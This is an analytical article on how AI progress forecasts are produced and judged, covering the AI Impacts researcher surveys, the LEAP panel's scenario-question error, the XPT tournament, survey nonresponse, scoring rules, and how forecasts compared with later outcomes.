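Fitting a curve to respondents' answers can produce dates they never considered. Suppose a respondent gives about 5% for 10 years, 11% for 20 years and 20% for 40 years. The simplest gamma curve, which assumes a constant chance per year, fits these answers almost exactly and reaches 50% after 124 years. The respondent gave no forecast beyond 40 years and may believe that the event will never happen, but every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. This matters most for full automation, because its median was 93 years away and the fixed-years questions usually stopped at 50 years. The date 2116 therefore depends partly on the shape of the curve.

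The LEAP question about AGI used a third form. Panelists first gave the probability that AGI would arrive before 2100, and then the year they would expect it if it did. The median expert answered 80% and 2050. Because the year is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, the overall chance by 2050 is roughly $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$, not 50%. Experts put the conditional 75% point at 2065, which gives $0.8 \times 0.75 = 60\%$, so the overall median falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These estimates are approximate because they multiply medians of separate answers.

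### The LEAP scenario error

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published its first LEAP report, for which panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. According to the report, the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

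The institute had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress that had taken place. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, noticed the mismatch, and the blogger titotal set out the mathematics in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A footnote in the report added to the confusion by describing a third question, about the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

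The difference is easy to see with numbers. Let $p$ be a panelist's probability of rapid progress, $a$ the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and $b$ the share that would choose it anyway if it did not. The share to expect is

$$s = p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

Panelists with very different beliefs could all have answered 23%:

| Belief in rapid progress ($p$) | Panel's choice if it happens ($a$) | Panel's choice if it does not ($b$) | Expected share ($s$) |
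|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 23% | 23% |
| 16% | 90% | 10% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 46% | 50% | 0% | 23% |

A panelist's answer equals their belief if they expect the whole panel to recognize rapid progress when it happens and never to see it when it doesn't. In most other cases the two differ.

The question in the footnote would have given different numbers again. In an example from titotal, a panelist believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% probability if it is not. Her probability that "rapid" is the most common choice is therefore $0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2$, or 36%.

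Even the correct answer to the literal question depends on how the institute scores it. The best answer is the average $s$ under squared error and the median outcome under absolute error, which for the panelist in the table's second row is 10%. The institute used squared error, but few people would calculate the average in the middle of a survey. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, later admitted misreading it.

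The institute corrected the report in several places and changed its public announcement. The text now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but the 23% is still poor evidence of what panelists thought, because some probably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others a forecast of the vote. Ezra Karger of the institute replied that the report's main findings rested on many other questions, and titotal agreed that the error did not invalidate them.

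Bouchard also objected to the scenarios because even the slow one included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, which Metaculus forecasters at the time did not expect until 2032. A panelist who expected less progress than that still had to choose "slow" as the closest match. The institute agreed to add the words "best matching" to its description of the results.

### Settling a question by vote

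The institute asked about the panel because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was slow or rapid, and no published statistic will settle the matter. A vote produces a definite answer, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Karger also argued that asking about the panel separates a forecaster's stubbornness from the outcome. Even if Bob will say progress was "rapid" whatever happens, his prediction of what his peers will say is still useful.

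When a panel's vote decides the outcome, every forecast is partly a forecast of how the panel will vote. Someone who gives a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" may think rapid progress is 50% likely, or may think the panel votes at random. One question cannot distinguish these beliefs. titotal proposes asking experts directly for the probability of each scenario, then asking which scenario the panel will choose most often and what share of the panel would recognize rapid progress. The direct question shows what the expert believes but cannot be scored objectively, while the other two can.

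LEAP's 2026 question about AGI is better constructed. Panelists estimated how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. This is a yes-or-no event, so their answers can be read as probabilities. The result still depends on who votes and on whether a panel still exists to vote. The institute planned LEAP as a three-year project, so if AGI arrives in 2050, someone will have to reassemble a panel, and its members may by then expect more of a machine than the 2025 standard in the definition.

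Metaculus relies on tests instead, but its general AI question still leaves room for judgment. It can resolve through a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses. A company could settle the question without running the tests if its statement seemed credible. Tests make cheating and disputes less likely than a vote does, but they are further from what people mean by AGI. A system that passes the four tests but is of little use in most jobs would meet Metaculus's criteria and probably lose the vote at LEAP.

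### Capability, deployment and social effect

Some forecasts that appear to conflict are about different stages of the same development. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

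The delay between stages varies. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, because software doesn't require rewiring buildings. Two forecasters could agree on the date of AGI but disagree by decades about when it will affect wages, if one expects AI to spread like electricity and the other expects it to spread like ChatGPT.

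In the 2026 survey, LEAP's experts gave on average a 70% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would at least match that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity, but their answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Most of them evidently expect systems well short of AGI to change society a great deal.

Sorting forecasts by stage removes only part of the disagreement. Unless respondents ignored the instructions, it does not explain the 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation, because both definitions concern capability. Differences in difficulty don't explain the dates well either. LEAP's AGI is in most respects an easier target than HLMI, because it excludes physical work, requires only 90% of tasks and allows a higher cost. Yet in 2026 LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050, conditional on AGI arriving, while AI researchers had given 2047 for HLMI three years earlier.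 LEAP's requirements of a product on the market and a favorable vote may explain some of this, but the two groups also contain different people, who may disagree about the pace of progress. In late 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a median of April 2030 for general AI, and part of the difference from LEAP comes from Metaculus's narrower tests.

Forecasters disagree even when they all answer the same question. In the 2023 survey, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. On LEAP's question about a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a probability of at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less. They all had the same definition, deadline and rules for settling the answer. Some may have read the rules more closely, but most of a gap that wide probably comes from different expectations about what AI will be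 able to do.

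## Surveys of AI researchers

The HLMI medians of 2061, 2060 and 2047 come from the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts led those rounds and another in 2024. She and her colleagues survey people who publish at leading AI conferences.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The 170 who replied gave a median of 2040 to 2050 for high-level machine intelligence, and expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, less than 30 years later. But 72 of the 170 had attended conferences on AGI. Of the conference attendees invited, 65% replied, compared with 10% of the members of a Greek AI association. People who attend AGI conferences probably already think AGI is worth working on, so a different mix of groups could have produced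 a different date.

The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* invited authors from two large machine learning conferences. Its 296 respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The researchers also resurveyed some participants from the 2016 survey. This group's combined median had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

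### Who receives an invitation

In 2023 Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could find contact details for who had published at the NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI conferences or in the journal JMLR. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had used only NeurIPS and ICML. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025, researchers receive an advance notice, an invitation, many reminders and an offer of payment, typically $50. In 2023 about 15% of those contacted answered at least one question, and 14% reached the end.

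This rule is transparent, and it keeps the organizers from picking experts who share their views. But it gives someone who has published one paper on medical images the same weight as the head of a large laboratory. People who publish at these venues do technical research, but they have not necessarily thought about where the field is going. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

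The full list of questions is too long for one sitting, so each respondent gets a random selection, and most questions go to between 5% and 50% of participants. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, although some critics took the smaller response totals as a sign that people were skipping questions. The HLMI question received 1,714 responses, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

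### From three answers to a median

Suppose one of those respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 25% within 20 years and 60% within 40 years. The gamma curve that the analysts fit to these answers has two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale, so it usually cannot pass exactly through three points, and they look for the closest fit. Here a shape of 2 and a scale of 20 years come very close:

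$$F(t) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{t}{20}\right)e^{-t/20}$$

This curve gives 9%, 26% and 59% at the three dates. It reaches 50% when $t$ is about 33.6 years, so the researcher's median is 2057. The researcher never named that year, but it falls between two dates they considered, so the shape of the curve has little influence on it.

The next step is to combine this researcher's curve with everyone else's. Suppose there are only two others, an optimist whose curve has a scale of 5 years and a skeptic whose curve has a scale of 80 years, both with the same shape of 2.

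| | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 31 years | Own median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 26% | 91% | 99% | 8 years |
| Researcher | 3% | 26% | 46% | 34 years |
| Skeptic | 0.2% | 3% | 6% | 134 years |
| Average curve | 10% | 40% | 50% | 31 years |

The published forecast would be 31 years, whereas averaging the three medians would give 59 years. Using the mean rather than the median also matters at any single date. At 20 years, for example, the median of the three probabilities is 26% and their mean is 40%. In its reanalysis of the surveys, AI Impacts acknowledges that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment.

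The early end of the average curve is easy to misread because a few optimistic forecasts can largely determine it. In the example, the average reaches 10% after five years, almost entirely because of the optimist, while the typical researcher's curve takes nearly eleven. The 2023 survey's 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 may likewise come mostly from a minority who thought HLMI was very close, so it doesn't mean that a typical AI researcher gave it a 10% chance.

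Chance variation in who answered has only a small effect on the result. At any given date each respondent contributes a number between 0 and 1 to the average, so the standard error is at most

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1714}} \approx 0.012,$$

and the 95% margin of error is at most about 2.4 percentage points. The average curve took twenty years to climb from 10% to 50%, or about two points a year, so a margin of this size moves the median by only a few years. By comparison, asking for years instead of probabilities moved it by 17. A larger sample would shrink the margin of error but would do nothing about the effect of wording, or about differences between the people who answer and those who do not.

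### How the forecasts moved

| Survey | Respondents | Venues | HLMI, 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 2047 | 24 |

The median date barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions were almost identical, but the 2023 survey covered four more venues, so part of the shift could come from the new respondents. AI Impacts reports that answers about existential risk stayed similar after the expansion, which makes a large effect on the dates less likely but doesn't test it directly.

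If the new systems caused most of the change, the 2022 respondents had not foreseen those systems or how much their release would change colleagues' minds. Their median summarized opinion in 2022 reasonably well, but a reader who planned around 2060 would have had to revise the plan by more than a decade the following year. The sampling margin of a few years greatly understates this uncertainty.

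The fourth survey, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents. The heading of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, so the same page is wrong to call the 2024 survey the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

### Milestones that have come due

Nobody can yet grade the HLMI forecasts to everyone's satisfaction, but the surveys also ask about narrower tasks, some of which now have clear outcomes. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gave the 2016 respondents' median dates for these:

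- The respondents expected machines to translate languages as well as an untrained but fluent human by 2024. Language models could do this for widely spoken languages by about then, so the forecast was roughly on time.
- They expected AI to write a high-school history essay worthy of a high grade by 2026. Language models were doing so by 2023, about three years early.
- They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee within about six years, or by 2022. No robot could, so this milestone came late.

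Three milestones are too few to estimate an error rate, but the pattern is plausible because language models improved faster than most researchers expected and robots improved more slowly. The 2016 respondents also predicted dates for truck driving (2027), retail work (2031) and surgery (2053). None of those dates has arrived yet.

The 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI would reach several milestones by 2028 (thezvi, *AI Impacts Survey*). These included building a payment-processing website from scratch, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help. AI agents could do both by late 2026.

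The largest known miss is in the 2024 survey. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. Twenty-one months after the survey, AI produced the Navier–Stokes proof. The proof was checked in Lean, although the Clay Institute's formal acceptance could take several years.

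Early arrivals are the first forecasting errors to show up, so such cases don't show that researchers' forecasts are always too late. If a milestone is forecast for 2054, reaching it sooner would prove the forecast too late, but nobody can prove the forecast too early before 2054. Old predictions of human-level AI had the opposite problem, since they could only fail by being too early. A fair tally would count only milestones whose forecast dates have passed. Among those, well-calibrated medians should be too early about half the time and too late about half the time.

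Researchers have also revised some of their forecasts heavily. In 2016, they expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2049. In 2023, they expected this by around 2030, according to AI Impacts' announcement of the results.

### The people who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers invited to take part in 2023 did not respond. If their views differ from those of the respondents, the median describes the respondents rather than the field.

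The 2023 survey's response rate of 15% is fairly normal for a survey of its kind. AI Impacts cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% but predicted only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had about 50% more respondents than the 2023 survey but a response rate of only 4%. These comparisons show that the organizers ran the survey competently, but not that the respondents are typical.

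Grace's main argument is that people had little opportunity to opt in or out based on their opinions. The 2023 invitation described the survey's topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the final page. Grace calculates that even if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried, the group's true median would be the answer now at about the 47.5th percentile, which is still 5% for the extinction questions.

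The same calculation can't limit the possible bias from people who never began the survey, because with 85% of the population missing, a worst-case assumption can put the median anywhere. Trusting the result requires assuming that the missing people are broadly similar to those who responded, and the evidence for that is indirect.

Some of the evidence comes from demographic details that the team looked up for many people who had not responded in 2023. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the population. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia, the group whose HLMI date was 11 years earlier, took part at 84% of the overall rate. If they made up half of the people invited, they would be about 42% of the respondents, and correcting the eight-point shortfall would move the published date only about one year earlier ($0.08 \times 11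 \approx 0.9$).

It is harder to check whether respondents and non-respondents differ in their opinions than in their degrees. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI, and some with no logo. All the combinations had initial response rates of 8% to 9%. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, and the rates could also be equal if one logo attracted worried researchers and put off an equal number of skeptics. In 2024 the team added a link for people to explain why they were declining. Only 12 people out of tens of thousands did so, and two of them gave as one reason that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

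The most convincing reply to the charge of bias is to compare respondents by how much they had thought about the subject. Those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as the whole group, so activists did not create that figure. But 5% is a popular round number, and the median can stay there even when many answers change. The comparison also concerns risk, and people who worry less about AI may also expect it soon. Comparing HLMI dates would be more useful for assessing the forecasts of progress.

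A reader of AI Impacts' 2023 announcement proposed a better remedy, which was to draw a smaller random sample and pay its members more. Grace also mentions paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect. Paying 300 people $300 each would cost $90,000, close to the roughly $100,000 the survey already spends on payments. If most of them answered and their median was also near 2047, the objection would be much weaker.

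### Little practice and quick answers

AI researchers are experts in building AI systems, but few have practice at assigning probabilities to events decades away. The survey pays them for completing it, whether or not their forecasts are accurate. AI Impacts does not seriously dispute this objection. Grace calls the predictions "inconsistent and unreliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

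The amount of disagreement alone shows that most individual answers must be poor. If two researchers give dates $a$ and $b$, and the event happens in year $x$, then

$$|a-x| + |b-x| \ge |a-b|.$$

Two people whose forecasts are forty years apart must be wrong by an average of at least twenty years. Grace points out that the group's combined forecast might still be good, because individual errors can cancel. They cancel only if some forecasts are too early and others too late. On the mathematics question, most respondents' forecasts were too late, so averaging could not correct the error.

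Lack of practice may also make small probabilities unreliable. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, one group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Its estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace doubts that the AI researchers made this kind of mistake, since someone who believes 0.0001% and feels they must enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. This argument is persuasive for the median, but the lowest answers are less trustworthy, and Grace agrees that many entries of 0% and 1% might stand for tiny fractions of a percent.

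The survey takes about a quarter of an hour, so respondents have little time to consider a question about the future of all human work. The team tested the questions by having people think aloud while they answered, which helps to catch misunderstandings but doesn't give respondents time to do research. There is some evidence that long reflection would not change the results dramatically. Respondents who had previously thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines gave similar, slightly higher probabilities of extinction. But those answers concern risk rather than dates, and having thought about a subject for years is different from making a careful forecast.

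More broadly, Grace defends the surveys by arguing that governments already act on guesses about AI when they decide whether to regulate it or speed it up, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are better than unstated ones. The surveys also refuted the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about it. Neither argument depends on the dates being accurate, so both support using the survey to learn what researchers think much more than they support treating 2047 as a planning date.

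### Twenty-one months to publication

Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. In October 2025 those results were still described as "coming soon". The 2023 results appeared as a preprint about three months after that survey and in a journal in October 2025. Grace defended releasing results before journal publication, saying that AI survey results are "much more interesting sooner than later".

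People continued to use the older figures. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues, writing for policymakers, presented the 2047 median as the result of the most recent large survey, although that figure was more than two years old and a newer set of answers had existed for over a year.

Despite the delay, the 2024 answers are just as useful for testing foresight, because respondents gave them before the events of 2025 and 2026. But they are a poor guide to what researchers believe now. The median forecast for HLMI moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were 14 months apart, and the 2024 answers were already 21 months old when they appeared.

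## Forecasting tournaments and standing expert panels

Forecasting tournaments and standing panels are meant to correct some weaknesses of one-off surveys such as Grace's. Organizers choose participants for their knowledge or past accuracy, offer prizes for good forecasts, ask for written reasons, let people revise their answers, and score the results.

The design of these tournaments and panels comes from the geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Sarma and colleagues cite that tournament as evidence that tracking accuracy over time can identify people and methods that do much better than simple baselines. The Forecasting Research Institute has applied the approach to AI in two projects, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 and LEAP, a panel that began in June 2025.

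| | Researcher survey, 2023 | XPT, 2022 | LEAP, since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,778 published AI researchers | 169 people, about half experts and half superforecasters | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public |
| Time spent | About 15 minutes | Often dozens of hours | Median of 44 minutes per survey (experts) |
| Reward for accuracy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chance to revise | No | Over several rounds | When a question returns |

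### The persuasion tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. It had 59 questions, many of them covering several dates, which is presumably why the institute counts 172 questions. The experts came mostly from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. Only about 30 AI experts answered the questions on AI catastrophes, so the XPT's expert forecasts on AI come from a small group.

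According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's results, participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up of either superforecasters or experts. Next, the organizers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for a second debate, and everyone forecast again.

The teams also summarized their members' arguments, and good summaries could win prizes. Rose Hadshar's account of the AI forecasts, written with the institute, lists the main arguments. Those against advanced AI coming soon included the poor record of earlier forecasts of it, and those in favor included recent progress that was faster than forecasters had predicted. Both points were true, but a forecaster can't work out from them how far to move a date.

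A tournament can reward accuracy directly when a question resolves in two years, but a question about 2100 resolves too late for that. For dates after 2030, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions came closest scored best. The reasoning is that careful people with the same evidence should end up near the truth, so the best way to predict their forecasts is to look for the truth oneself. The method's weakness is that it gives no credit to someone who is right for a reason that few others accept.

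Superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so familiarity may explain their advantage.

The organizers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce agreement, but the two groups did not agree about AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts.

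Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried others were. The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it is far more capable should forecast much more risk by 2100 than by 2024. The second is more convincing, because the researchers could check those estimates against how worried the others actually were.

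### The first 38 results

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved by then. Two of the AI questions concerned MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in 57 subjects, and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given a 25% probability to the actual result on MMLU, while superforecasters had given 7.2%. On QuALITY the figures were 43.5% and 20.1%. Across these two results and two in mathematics, the average probability was 24.6% for experts and 9.7% for superforecasters.

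Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. Experts gave the MMLU result about 3.5 times the probability that superforecasters did, and the QuALITY result about 2.2 times. If the two results were independent, together they would favor the experts by about 7.5 to 1, but the evidence is weaker because the same improvements in language models raised both scores.

An earlier experiment found a similar difference. From 2021 to 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared benchmark forecasts with results, and both AI experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress. Sarma and colleagues report that by the second year the machine learning researchers' calibration had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

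On climate technology, XPT participants made the opposite mistake.

| Outcome in 2024 | Expert median | Superforecaster median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. This may partly explain why the two groups' overall accuracy was almost identical. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. Similar overall accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the two groups are equally good at forecasting AI.

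Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to the gap between the 50th and 3rd percentiles. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th.

Individual forecasters did not beat either the "no change" baseline or the trend baseline. There is weak evidence that the group median did slightly better than "no change", but it did not beat the trend.

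The Forecasting Research Institute gives two reasons. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities whose trends continued, and many others concerned unlikely events that did not happen. On an unlikely event, a rule that in effect says "never" usually beats an honest forecaster. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening. The expected Brier score is

$$0.02 \times 1^2 = 0.02$$

for someone who always answers 0%, and

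$$0.02 \times 0.98^2 + 0.98 \times 0.02^2 = 0.0196$$

for someone who answers 2%. The honest answer is better on average, but only by 0.0004, and it scores worse in 98% of cases. With ten independent events of this kind, there is an 82% chance that none will happen and "never" will win on every question.

The success of these baselines is weak evidence about how to forecast AI. Scores on MMLU and QuALITY rose more than even the superforecasters expected, so a forecast of no change would almost certainly have been less accurate than theirs.

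### LEAP's panel

The XPT collected forecasts over five months in 2022. LEAP surveys a standing panel about once a month, with five or six new questions each time. The institute planned to start repeating some questions in the second year. Following the same people over time lets researchers distinguish changes in opinion from changes in who answers. Surveys of AI researchers allow this only for the few people who happened to take part more than once.

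LEAP also chooses its experts differently from Grace's team, which invites everyone who has published at certain conferences. The institute looked for people whom a policymaker might consult. By the third wave, LEAP had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions, which shows where expert opinion is unusual. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist in 18% of US work hours in 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public. But most of the public group had taken part enthusiastically in the institute's earlier studies, so they are probably more practiced than a random sample of Americans.

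Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and superforecasters receive $1,000. Participants can win additional prizes for accuracy and for their written reasons, which people and language models judge together. The organizers keep the criteria for judging the reasons secret so that participants can't tailor their writing to those criteria.

Because many LEAP questions ask for percentiles, the Brier score alone isn't enough. A standard rule for percentiles gives a penalty $L$ that depends on the forecast $x$, the outcome $y$ and the percentile $\tau$ written as a fraction:

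$$L = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-x) & \text{if } y \ge x \\ (1-\tau)(x-y) & \text{if } y < x \end{cases}$$

If a panelist gives 9% as the 25th percentile for work hours, the penalty is $0.75 \times 4 = 3$ when the outcome is 5% and $0.25 \times 4 = 1$ when it is 13%. Under this rule, the best answer is the value that the panelist thinks has a one-in-four chance of being too high.

Of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's recruitment lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one of the first three surveys. Others joined after invited experts recommended them. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of the people invited. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents.

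The institute corrects for this by raking, a method common in opinion polling. It gives more weight to people from underrepresented groups and less to those from overrepresented ones until the weighted panel resembles the list of invitees. The published medians from Grace's surveys have no equivalent correction. Raking changed the panel's main results very little, which suggests that imbalances in the traits the institute measured did not distort them much. But raking assumes that the laboratory employees who answered think like those who didn't, and the method provides no way to check this.

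A panel can also lose members over time. The number of experts completing the survey fell 23% between the first and second waves, then only 4% between the second and third.

### Changes of mind between 2025 and 2026

In wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP for the first time repeated a question from its first wave. The question was where AI would rank in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 for technologies of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 for technologies of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the average answers of people who took part both times.

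| Group | Wave 1, summer 2025 | Wave 8, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The 264 experts and superforecasters in this comparison had come to expect a larger impact from AI. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters changed more, which halved the gap between them and the experts. In the XPT, months of argument had not made the two groups converge on extinction. Nine months of news about AI may have been more persuasive, but the LEAP question was also less contentious, and LEAP panelists can see one another's results when the institute publishes them.

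Individual forecasts changed much more than the averages. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a whole level, and 11% lowered theirs by that much. It is hard to see what news in those nine months could have justified such a large reduction, so some of the movement is probably noise. A change in one expert's forecast is therefore much weaker evidence than a change in the panel's.

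LEAP's AGI dates also come from Wave 8. The median was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The Richter scale question was the only one repeated from an earlier wave, so LEAP has no earlier medians to compare with these dates.

Superforecasters were far more skeptical than experts in the XPT, but they are no longer reliably the more cautious group. In the XPT, they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. As recently as wave 4, in late 2025, superforecasters tended to expect less progress than experts where the groups disagreed. By spring 2026, they expected AI to complete day-long software tasks sooner than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in the next wave, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that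 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%.

### LEAP forecasts and what happened

The clearest early miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In wave 4, which closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hard section to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

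The hard section contained only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points, and the experts' 14% amounted to about two problems. According to a reader's comment on the institute's article, the best models had each solved one problem when the survey began, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The earlier models had solved three different problems between them, according to the same comment, which makes the jump to five look less dramatic. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Chance could explain some of the surprise, but it is unlikely to explain progress that the median expert had expected to take five years.

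In October 2026, Todd, who is a LEAP panelist, compared several of the panel's forecasts with events. He gives an even higher score for LiveCodeBench Pro, 53% by the end of 2025. On 15 problems that would be eight correct answers, so he and the institute may be describing different models or sets of problems. Todd had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average for every group on the panel but still much too low.

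Superforecasters also underestimated company revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies at the end of the year may be too high.

The third comparison is harder to interpret. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But the organizers had given them a starting value of 2%, taken from an early version of a study. A later version implies about 4.1% for November 2024. If the 5.7% belongs to the same series, AI use at work grew by about 40%, whereas the panelists had expected it to double. They underestimated the level of use but overestimated its growth, and much of the error came from that starting value.

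Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The panel's worst errors so far concern what AI can do rather than how it has changed the economy. These comparisons are few, and one participant chose them. The institute has commented on individual results but has apparently not yet published scores for the whole panel.

Todd's explanation of his own mistakes may also apply to other forecasters. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. He also overlooked that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects a low score to gain the same number of points each year will therefore forecast too small a rise. More time or money would not necessarily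 correct either mistake. The median superforecaster in LEAP's first three waves spent 90 minutes on each survey, twice as long as the median expert.

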